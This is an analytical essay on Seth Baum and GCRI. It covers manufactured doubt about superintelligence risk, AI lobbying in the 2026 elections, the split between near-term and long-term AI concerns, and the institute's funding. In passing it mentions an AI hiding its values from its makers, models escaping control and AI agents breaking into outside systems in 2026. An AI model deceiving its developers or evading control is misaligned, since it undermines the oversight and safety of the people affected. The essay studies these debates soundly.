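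A researcher who has doubted for years that superintelligence is possible might accept money from an AI company to write about it. By Baum's definition, her doubt is honest because she wants to find the truth, but the company's use of it is dishonest because the company wants to avoid regulation. Something like this may have happened with the geneticist C. C. Little, who led the tobacco industry's committee and believed that cancer came from genetic weakness, not smoking. Baum says that such people may be sincere and still fail intellectually if they start from the desired conclusion and fit the analysis to it. But outsiders can rarely tell whether the conclusion or the analysis came first, and the researcher herself may not know.

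A campaign is easier to judge than any one person in it. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts are worried about superintelligence and 20 are not. A company pays 15 of the sceptics to write articles and speak to officials, while only five of the worried experts get the same attention. The officials hear three sceptics for every worried expert, although worried experts outnumber sceptics four to one. They get a false impression of expert opinion even though every expert has said what they believe.

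The company is therefore responsible for misleading people even if every researcher it pays is sincere. Its motives also do not make the researchers' arguments wrong. Outsiders can check whether the company also funds people who disagree with it and lets them publish unwelcome results, and whether its private views match its public ones.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, instead call people denialists if they dismiss the danger, and sceptics if they accept some danger but question how great it is. This distinction is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing people's motives, but it does not identify manufactured doubt. It would class a philosopher who sincerely thinks superintelligence is impossible as a denialist, and a lobbyist who cynically concedes "some risk" as a sceptic. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy decline to say whether any particular sceptic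 has a hidden motive, and suggest that readers consider the possibility on both sides.

Baum advised honest sceptics to avoid speaking engagements where others would use their remarks as a political tool. The advice applies to him too, since a company fighting regulation could quote his doubts about an imminent takeover. But officials will not hear a sound argument if the people who hold it stay silent.

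### Preventing and correcting false claims

A month after the first paper, Baum published *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He explained in GCRI's *October Newsletter* that the first paper covered the problem and the second covered solutions. His clearest example of misinformation was Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI. Baum's survey had already found projects trying to do so, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university.

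Baum also counts claims that may later prove false as misinformation. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether a dangerous AI could hide its values from its makers, so for any given AI system, one of them is spreading misinformation by this definition. The definition is too broad. People who defend a reasonable position and turn out to be wrong have not misled anyone, and penalties suited to false statements about known facts would discourage them from debating. Baum mostly avoids the problem by using Pinker's remark as his example.

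His main recommendation, to prevent misinformation before trying to correct it, comes from research on memory. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire and then learned there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked about it, but still cited the chemicals when explaining the fire. People may also remember a claim but forget being told it was false.

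Baum proposed several ways to stop false claims from spreading:

- **Education:** Experts could brief prominent people who have not yet made up their minds. Climate researchers had done this with television weather forecasters, who are many people's main source of environmental science.
- **Reputation:** Critics could make false claims more costly. In one experiment, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen American state legislators, warning them of the damage if fact-checkers caught them in a falsehood. These legislators made significantly fewer false statements.
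- **Pressure from employees:** Google's staff had recently campaigned successfully against its work on a military AI project, and AI workers could oppose misinformation in the same way.
- **Better debates:** Journalists could cover open questions, such as how governments should regulate AI, instead of questions with known answers.

He thought legal penalties were less promising. The tobacco case took ten years from the lawsuit to the decision on appeal, and courts would struggle to establish facts about a technology that does not exist.

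Baum recommended responding to false claims that have already spread by explaining why they are wrong and what is true, since a bare denial can reinforce them. Later experiments have often failed to reproduce this "backfire effect", but a full explanation is still more informative. Warning people about a false claim in advance can also help them learn to resist it. Affirming what the listener values first may help too. For example, an AI researcher who fears for the field's reputation might listen more openly after hearing that the field's work is important.

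Baum also wanted experts to work towards consensus and publicize it, because people are more likely to accept climate science when they learn how much scientists agree. But he acknowledged that experts agreed on little about superintelligence. Most of the research he used concerns questions with known answers, such as whether vaccines cause autism. The methods suit a factual claim like Pinker's. If campaigners used them on open questions, they could make people confident about things that nobody knows.

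### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Tobacco companies were hiding strong evidence, and anyone who denied the danger of smoking in 1960 had to explain away studies of people who had become ill. People who doubted the danger of superintelligence in 2018 had only theoretical arguments to answer. The uncertainty in Baum's third premise makes doubt easy to promote, but also more reasonable.

Baum's historical cases are also selective, because the danger was real in each of them. Sometimes an industry disputes a danger and is right. Baum himself mentions the widespread belief that nuclear power causes great medical harm, and he cites research indicating that the harm is much lower than people think. A nuclear company that questioned this belief would have had a profit motive and also the better evidence.

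The best reply is that manufactured doubt is dishonest whether or not the danger is real. If a company's engineers believe its AI could escape control but the company calls this science fiction in its advertisements, it is deceiving people even if the engineers are mistaken. A company can also abuse uncertainty by insisting on proof before any regulation. Baum argued that the world cannot wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic, because by then it might be too late.

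This reply preserves the comparison with tobacco but implies that manufactured doubt about AI risk is harder to detect. Doctors could check tobacco advertisements against published medical research, whereas outsiders might need an AI company's internal messages and test results to show that it was manufacturing doubt.

The comparison with tobacco has become closer for some AI dangers since 2018. AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, so a company that dismissed the danger of AI hacking would now be contradicting documented events. There is still no comparable record for takeover by a superintelligence.

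### Lobbying and elections

Companies have since spent heavily on AI policy, as Baum thought they might. *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI issues for software and services companies in 2025. Across all industries, Public Citizen found more than 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and said the vast majority represented corporate interests. The count includes people who lobbied on data centres and self-driving vehicles, so many of them may never have discussed catastrophic risk.

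The 2026 congressional elections are more revealing, because the donors were openly divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours light regulation, received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, a rival group that wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. By contrast, no cigarette company in Baum's account of the tobacco industry paid to elect politicians who wanted stricter rules.

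The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary. Overall, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were in safe seats.

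Election results may be a poor measure of the network's influence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, accused the network of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules. If she is right, its main effect would be to deter politicians from proposing rules, which election results would not show.

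Leading the Future's public case does not depend on doubt about superintelligence. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt describes its candidates in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* as "pro-innovation" and in favour of a national regulatory framework. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* says a key dispute between the AI-linked groups is whether such a framework should override state laws. A politician who accepts that AI might be catastrophic could take either side of that dispute.

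The network does resemble the other industries Baum describes in one way: those industries used neutral-sounding organizations to hide their role. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. This makes it harder to find out who is behind a message, whether or not the message is honest.

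Some politicians use doubt about AI risk to argue against regulation. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, quotes the congressman Jay Obernolte calling licences for the most advanced AI "the wrong path". He said the possible harms of AI were serious but "do not include an army of evil robots". Baum feared that people would dismiss AI takeover in this way to oppose a specific rule. But Obernolte may well believe what he said, and the quotation does not show that any company persuaded him.

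Any attempt to convince Americans that AI is harmless has failed. In an exit poll reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Baum correctly anticipated that companies would have the money and motive to resist regulation. So far, though, most of the visible effort has gone into influencing elections and which government makes the rules. There is little sign of a campaign to cast doubt on the idea of superintelligence.

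### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

Other critics accuse AI companies of doing the opposite and promoting talk of extreme risk because it helps them. Baum also anticipated this, comparing it to "greenwashing", in which a polluting company advertises its small environmental projects. He noted that some people already suspected AI technologists of something similar, but left the political use of exaggerated fears about superintelligence for future research.

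A company that warns its AI may become too powerful to control could persuade investors that the AI is powerful and make itself look responsible. It may also get rules it finds acceptable, since a large company can afford licences and safety tests more easily than a new competitor can, and rules about future systems may not affect its current products.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* claims that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and points to American and British policies aimed at speculative future systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes a related habit of treating AGI as inevitable, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that his company knew how to build it. If people accept that AGI is coming, they may stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only who should, which favours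 the companies already trying.

Some of the companies' behaviour supports the charge. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, companies spent 2023 saying they were concerned about safety and supported regulation. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, argues in its *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear of AI has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule, so they now try to shape the rules instead.

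OpenAI's policy plan can be read in the same way. According to jeanne-s's essay *OpenAI policy plan*, the company acknowledges that its models might escape its control and asks governments for "common-sense" regulation, despite years of lobbying and political manoeuvring.

Altman's reversal does not fit well with the charge that OpenAI wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, because a company with that aim would have gone on asking for them. The reversal makes more sense if the early statements were meant to improve OpenAI's image and required little of the company until lawmakers proposed something specific. Altman may also have sincerely wanted regulation but thought this provision was a bad one. The AI Now Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its account of the companies is not neutral either.

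The idea of dangerous machines predates the AI companies. Samuel Butler wrote about machines supplanting humans in 1863, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom's book and Barrett and Baum's fault tree also came from outside the companies. But a company can selectively publicize sincere warnings as easily as sincere doubts. It might publicize experts who worry about a distant superintelligence and ignore those who worry about the product it is about to release.

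Anthropic is harder to judge because it gave about $40 million to a group that wants stricter oversight, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a speech to Congress. But it could have made the donation because it believes its own warnings, because it expects regulation to hurt its competitors more, or because it wants to win public trust. Seeing whether Anthropic still supports a rule that delays one of its best products would be more informative.

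People who study AI risk, like companies, have an interest in how seriously others take it. Baum wrote that people deeply concerned about extreme catastrophes may be predisposed to believe certain claims about superintelligence, just as AI researchers may be predisposed to reject them. His institute has received grants to study AI risk, so it has a financial as well as an intellectual reason to think the risk deserves attention.

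## Medium-term AI and the near-term and long-term camps

Much of the honest disagreement about AI risk is over which dangers deserve attention. Some experts want to concentrate on the harm AI is already doing, and others on a catastrophe that more advanced AI might cause. Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". He thought their quarrel wasted energy, and from 2016 to 2020 he looked for work that both could support.

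### What each camp argues

In a 2016 newspaper article that Baum considered typical of the presentists, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. One of her examples was US criminal assessment software whose racial bias led to harsher sentences for African Americans. Presentists can point to documented harm and to people who could reduce it now. Future AI is much harder to reason about, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Because money, talent and officials' time are limited, presentists fear that speculative dangers divert them from people AI already hurts. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made a similar case in 2023.

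Futurists give the many people who might live in the future the same weight as people alive today, so they think even a small chance that AI will kill everyone deserves attention, however far off that might be. When Oren Etzioni dismissed concern about AI more than 25 years away, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that distant events can still be worth caring about.

Baum noticed that both camps appeal to equality. Presentists object to software that treats people worse because of their race, and futurists object to policies that ignore people because they will live later. He acknowledged that the futurist position can seem harsh, since futurists may give biased prison sentences lower priority than a danger that never arises.

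Part of the dispute is factual, because presentists claim that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of this claim, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harm. It questions both steps, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harm.

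### Baum's proposed realignment

Baum (2016) first argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some actions would address both sets of dangers. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, developed the argument by asking why people care about AI at all. He found two kinds of motive in each camp, which gives four groups:

| | Interested mainly in AI itself | Interested mainly in its effects on society |
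|---|---|---|
| Near-term AI | Engineers improving existing systems | Critics of biased sentencing software |
| Long-term AI | Researchers trying to build general intelligence | Philosophers worried about AI takeover |

Baum thought the difference between the columns mattered more than the difference between the rows. He called people in the left column "intellectualists" and those in the right column "societalists", and sided with the societalists because he thought everyone has a responsibility to help society. Societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most, which he regarded as normal ethical and political debate. But he thought it was needless to let that debate get in the way of measures that would help with both near-term and long-term AI.

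He proposed three such measures. One was to make concern for society a normal part of AI research. More researchers would then work on social effects, fewer would resist such work, and the norm might last until the AI now considered long-term became near-term. Another was to do technical research that applies to any AI. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, considered the problems relevant to both present and future systems.

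The third was policy. Work on current AI teaches lawyers and officials about the technology, brings AI experts into government and can create lasting institutions. Baum also cited a proposal to write rules in general terms, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that they still apply when the technology changes. Such a general rule would only postpone the argument, because the camps disagree about what is more beneficial.

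Baum recommended emphasizing near-term issues in practice, since researchers and officials care more about them. Presentists would gain from this, but they have reason to be wary that their causes would partly serve to recruit futurists. One benefit Baum listed was that some people drawn in by near-term issues might come to care about the far future.

Shared measures also don't remove the need to choose between near-term and long-term work. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and can spend only $4 million of it on shared measures. It must still divide the other $6 million between, for example, auditing sentencing software and studying how to contain a superintelligence. Baum gave good reasons to think the camps can agree on some spending, but he did not estimate how much.

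### Defining medium-term AI

Two years later, in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) suggested that the camps might also share an interest in the medium term. He defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building without a major breakthrough, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI comes between them.

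Baum marked the end of the near term by feasibility, because presentists emphasize it, and the start of the long term by capability, because futurists emphasize that. Since the definition sets no dates, AI installed in a B-52 bomber in 2020 would still count as near-term AI if the aircraft flew with it in the 2050s. Ted Parson and colleagues, whose earlier work Baum built on, defined the medium term by AI's effects on society instead. In *Artificial intelligence in strategic context*, they described a middle period in which AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control.

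Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that, at some point in the medium term, AI and its social issues will be important to both presentists, who focus on near-term AI, and futurists, who focus on long-term AI. Autonomous weapons are one example. Near-term AI cannot adequately distinguish enemy fighters from civilians, but medium-term AI might, so presentists who worry about civilian deaths have reason to follow its development. Futurists do too, because a military arms race could continue into a race to build AGI.

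The hypothesis is false if the middle period is a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. Baum illustrated this with two sketched curves, one falling and one rising. In a simpler version, presentists care about the next *a* years, futurists care about the last *b* years before AGI, and AGI is *T* years away. Their interests overlap if

a + b > T

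If presentists care about the next 10 years (*a*) and the long-term camp cares about the 15 years before AGI (*b*), the two periods overlap when AGI is 20 years away. If AGI is 50 years away, neither camp cares about the period from year 10 to year 35. A long wait for AGI therefore makes the hypothesis less likely, unless AI techniques and their social effects change so little that presentists stay interested.

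The hypothesis would also be false if developers could reach AGI by straightforwardly applying existing techniques, since there would be no middle period. Baum noted that the earliest forecasts put AGI within the near term. In that case both camps would care about the same systems, so the purpose of the hypothesis could be met even if it were false.

Baum looked for continuity between the near and long terms in four areas. He found the strongest support for it in governance, because institutions last. The United Nations Security Council still has the permanent members it had after the Second World War, so an AI body founded in the 2020s might still exist when AGI arrives. He also found some support in military AI, since armed forces plan decades ahead and were already studying AGI.

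The evidence on cooperation between developers was unclear. Treaties are hard to negotiate, and chip manufacturers could demand cooperation but would gain little from it. For corporate AI, the hypothesis depended on whether research towards AGI would make money in the short term. The investment that general-purpose AI has since attracted strengthens the hypothesis in this case.

All this concerns what the camps *should* find important, given their values. Baum did not ask any presentists or futurists for their views, and he acknowledged that their actual reactions mattered more for bridging the divide.

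### Where the AI agents of 2026 fit

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are near-term AI by Baum's definition because they already exist. They were probably medium-term when he wrote, since the path from the language models of early 2020 to today's agents was far from clear. He had said the categories would shift over time.

Agents are better described as medium-term under Parson and colleagues' definition, because they are changing how people work but remain mostly under human control, despite the break-ins of 2026. People disagree about whether any agent has human-level general intelligence. Anyone who thinks one does would have to call it both near-term and long-term, because Baum defined the two ends of his scale in different ways.

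The category therefore has a practical weakness, because AI stops being medium-term as soon as someone builds it, and a presentist can always wait until then to consider it. Agents already exist, so they fit the hypothesis's terms poorly, but they support its underlying idea that the two camps can share concerns. A break-in harms a real organization today, which concerns presentists, and is also evidence about how well people can control more capable AI, which concerns futurists.

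### Other ways to bridge the divide

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to change how the two camps think about each other's work. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), they argued that it was a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Their proposal would require less change than Baum's, since researchers could keep their existing priorities while paying more attention to the connections.

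In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) wanted to replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they might be. A researcher who studies whether today's recommendation algorithms will weaken democracy over fifty years is working on existing AI but long-term effects, so neither label fits. Answering the four questions separately would make disagreements clearer but might not reduce them.

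In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas approached AI policy through the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, one person might support independent audits of AI to catch discrimination, and another to give auditors experience before more dangerous systems arrive. This approach is close to Baum's search for shared measures, but it does not call for the two camps to see themselves as one group.

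*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harm from AI could make other existential risks worse, which gives futurists their own reason to care about it. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods weakened trust in governments, countries might handle a pandemic or nuclear crisis less well. The value to futurists of presentist work on such harms depends on probabilities that the paper leaves to later research.

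### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the presentists' fear in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others read about immediate harm or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

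Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

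These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But participants could rate both dangers highly, while a government or foundation has to divide a fixed budget. The more serious form of the presentists' complaint is that existential risk displaces other issues in funding and regulation, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the findings leave this question open.

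Some evidence supports Baum's advice to emphasize near-term issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

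### How separate the researchers are

The camps now usually go by the names "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which correspond roughly to presentists and futurists. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random.

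Their claim that the links between the camps are unusually fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but they still lay on 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. The camps also overlap more than the 83.1% suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work matching keywords from both fields.

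In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat the other field. They collected 3,555 papers, used a language model to score the 3,536 with available full texts, and checked a sample of the scores by hand. They classed 95.4% of the scored papers as "disengaged" from the other field. Of the rest, they classed 72 as coexisting with it, 59 as building a bridge to it and 32 as confronting it. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

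Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also counts papers that had no reason to mention them, such as one on correcting noisy data. The 95.4% figure is therefore better evidence of specialization than of hostility.

Their results give less support to Baum's hope that technical research would bring people together. Both fields study how to make AI resist attacks and misuse, yet none of the 59 bridging papers addressed this kind of robustness. The bridging papers more often dealt with human values, combining safety methods for training AI with ethical questions about whose values it should learn.

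Researchers' own views suggest the gap is partly about methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with different backgrounds largely agreed on how serious four risks were, including human extinction and biased decisions. But technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines and saw less value in studies of people than social researchers did. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite the two fields, so participants were probably more open to collaboration than most researchers.

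### Power and values

The main objection to all these proposals is that the camps disagree about power and values as well as timing. On this view, discrimination by AI results from who builds it and who profits, and more safety research at the same companies would not change that. When AI safety advocates published open letters about extreme risk in 2023, critics accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors and ignoring present harm, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy groups in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk.

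Money makes the objection more pressing. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at the conference "the safety groups have money and presence". An ethics researcher with less of both may reasonably worry that a joint agenda would mostly reflect the safety groups' priorities.

The 2023 dispute is also evidence that time is not the main problem. Both camps had a powerful existing system to worry about after ChatGPT's release, but they still disagreed about what the danger was and whom to trust with it. Medium-term AI can give the camps a common subject, but they could still want opposite things done about it.

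The best reply is that cooperation does not require shared values. Baum expected societalists to bargain and compromise as politicians do, and Stix and Maas's agreements would let each side keep its own reasons for agreeing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh go further and suggest that merging the communities or their worldviews may not be desirable, because separate groups can pursue different ideas. They recommend working together on particular problems instead.

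This reply is convincing for measures that leave the balance of power mostly unchanged, such as training officials to understand AI, but less so for a licence that only the largest companies can afford. A futurist might accept the resulting concentration of power to prevent a catastrophe, while a presentist might see it as the harm that regulation should prevent.

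## Money, staff and output of a small remote institute

GCRI has always worked with little money. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*, GCRI had a budget of around $140,000 and the equivalent of one and a half full-time workers in 2018, when it published six research papers and discussed AI policy with congressional staff. Over the next three years it nearly tripled its budget and grew to five people. By the end of 2024 only Baum was left on the core team.

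### A project inside a larger charity

GCRI's fiscal sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), dates from 1994. The University of Washington's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs* explains that SEE treats its projects as extensions of its own mission. Donors to GCRI therefore give to SEE and can claim a tax deduction, and GCRI does not have to set up its own charity. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Baum put SEE's fee at 6.5%. If the fee applies to a whole grant, GCRI receives $233,750 of a $250,000 grant.

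The arrangement also makes GCRI harder to examine. Most American charities file public tax returns that show their income and spending, but a project inside SEE does not file its own. Outsiders have to rely on GCRI's annual reports, which give budgets only as round numbers, and on Baum's CV.

GCRI has no central office, and its staff work from wherever they live. Baum argued that this helps it recruit senior people, who are often unwilling to move. Because its staff already worked remotely, GCRI had little to reorganize when the COVID-19 pandemic closed other institutes' offices.

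Many of the people who write GCRI's papers have never been on its staff. Baum's CV lists some co-authors as his advisees, assistants or interns, including Kelly Hostetler, who worked on the 2013 model of inadvertent nuclear war, and Timothy Maher, who worked on the geoengineering paper. Others are established researchers elsewhere, such as Gary Ackerman, a professor at the University at Albany and one of GCRI's senior advisors. He was the first author of a 2024 survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19, published with Baum and four others.

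### Who paid

Baum's CV of May 2025 lists the following grants and donations to GCRI, by funder and year.

| Funder | Amounts by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | 2017: $15,000; 2018: $310,000; 2019: $250,000; 2021: $200,000; 2022: $200,000 | $975,000 |
| Donors giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020: $140,000; 2021: $257,000; 2024: $53,000 | $450,000 |
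| US Department of Homeland Security | 2013–14: $50,000; 2014–15: $35,000; 2015–16: $100,000 | $185,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015: $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2014: $3,000; 2015: $55,000 | $58,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2018: $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | 2012: $8,658 | $8,658 |
| Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | 2011–12: $8,400 | $8,400 |
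| **All funders** | 2011–2024 | **$1,810,058** |

Baum's CV lists only "select major items", so the total is not GCRI's whole income or its budget. According to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, GCRI had received nearly $450,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. The CV shows only $397,000 up to then, so at least one sizeable grant or several small ones are probably missing. The year of a grant can also differ from the year of the work it funded. The $250,000 that Irlam's foundation gave for AI projects in 2018 paid for work in 2019.

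Even if the true total is considerably higher, it is small for fourteen years of work. In an early survey, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy put the budgets of the field's two largest groups at about $1.1 million each for a single year.

The list also shows that GCRI has had few donors. Irlam's foundation gave 54% of the total. From 2017 onwards, the foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for 98% of the listed money. The fund passes on money from wealthy individuals, in GCRI's case mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to GCRI's announcement at the time, the $140,000 it received in 2020 came from Tallinn ($90,000) and the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb ($50,000).

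### From homeland security to AI

In its first two years, GCRI had only about $17,000 in listed grants and donations. Baum was also working as a climate researcher at Columbia University and Pennsylvania State University, so he did not have to rely on GCRI alone for income.

The Department of Homeland Security was GCRI's largest funder from 2013 to 2016. Three of the department's four grants, worth $135,000, funded research on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. The fourth, worth $50,000, was for studying failures in systems that verify identity on computer networks. GCRI says it generally avoids funding that would take it too far from global catastrophic risk, but judging by its title, this project was closer to ordinary computer security.

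The department's grant programme then closed. In a statement on its finances for 2018 and 2019, GCRI explained that government funders, including the National Science Foundation, generally prefer risks they consider more probable and less speculative. An institute that studies unprecedented events is therefore poorly suited to most public funding.

Private donors were more willing, but they usually wanted work on a particular risk. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation paid for an initial assessment of the probability and impacts of nuclear war, and GCRI published a model of each in 2018. The superintelligence grant that drew Baum and Barrett towards AI also came in 2015. Irlam's foundation gave six grants between 2017 and 2022, all for AI. The first was $15,000 for a study of geopolitics, and the second was $60,000 for interviews with AGI projects. The other four were each $200,000 or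 more. The foundation's first $250,000 grant was more than GCRI had raised in any previous year.

GCRI was open about how funding affected its choice of subjects. Late in 2018 it listed seven topics it wanted to study and said the mix would depend largely on what it could get funded. Its *2019 Annual Report* (2019) said that most of its work had been on AI, that it had had no opportunity to study nanotechnology or the aftermath of catastrophes, and that it would especially have welcomed money for comparing risks with one another. The integrated assessment that GCRI had called its flagship in 2015 was therefore the kind of work its funders were least likely to pay for, which helps explain why it remained unfinished.

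GCRI's publications did not always follow its funding. In 2021 all nine were about AI. In 2022 GCRI again said its research had focused heavily on AI, thanks to Irlam's funding, but only one of that year's nine publications, a study of the value of nonhumans, dealt with AI even in part. The others covered natural disasters, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, space and Ord's book *The Precipice*. Some of the difference arose because papers often appear a year or more after the grant that pays for them. The rest reflects a change of direction after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Baum began writing about the risk of nuclear escalation and speaking to journalists.

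General support makes such changes easier than funding for a named project. In 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave GCRI general support, which GCRI could spend on whatever seemed most urgent. Irlam's money gave GCRI more stability but tied much of its research to one risk.

### Growth and contraction

At the end of 2018 GCRI set out to raise $1.5 million to employ Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville, its director of communications, full-time for three years, with a little left for other people. The plan required about $500,000 a year, but GCRI's budget did not reach that level in any year for which the table below gives a figure.

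| Year | Budget | Core team | New publications | People advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $140,000 | Baum full-time; Barrett and de Neufville part-time | 6 | Programme not yet started |
| 2019 | About $250,000 | De Neufville now also full-time | 5 | More than 50 |
| 2021 | About $400,000 | Five people | 9 | 81 |
| 2022 | About $350,000 | Four people until the end of the year | 9 | 54 |
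| 2023 | Not given | Baum and Barrett | 2 | 43 |
| 2024 | Not given | Baum alone by the end of the year | 5 | 23 |

GCRI added two people to its leadership trio. McKenna Fitzgerald joined in 2020 and led that year's survey of AGI projects, and Andrea Owe, an ethicist, was hired full-time in 2021. De Neufville left in December 2021 after eight years with GCRI, and Fitzgerald and Owe left a year later.

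Barrett's work also moved partly outside GCRI. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes how a grant from Irlam paid for him to start a GCRI project advising a US government agency on a framework for managing AI risk. The project went well enough to attract more money and grew, but he continued it through two organizations in Berkeley, California, and GCRI did not gain a full-time director of research.

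GCRI said that the people who left wanted to pursue other activities, and it did not blame a shortage of money. When Fitzgerald and Owe left, it had enough in reserve to operate for about another year, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2022), and was not seeking funds for a larger team. But Baum's CV lists no new grants for 2023 and only $53,000 for 2024, just over an eighth of the 2021 budget. Even if money did not cause the departures, GCRI would have found it hard to replace them.

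GCRI's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not include a budget. The institute has since moved to a new website, and it is unclear whether GCRI has published an annual report for 2025.

### What the output cost

GCRI's budget per publication was about $23,000 in 2018, $50,000 in 2019, $44,000 in 2021 and $39,000 in 2022. On these figures, GCRI became less efficient as it grew. The comparison is rough because many papers appear after the year in which GCRI paid for most of the work. GCRI gave this delay as one reason for its low publication count in 2019. It also said that de Neufville had needed time to settle into a full-time job, and that it had been writing slowly, perhaps too slowly, to keep standards high.

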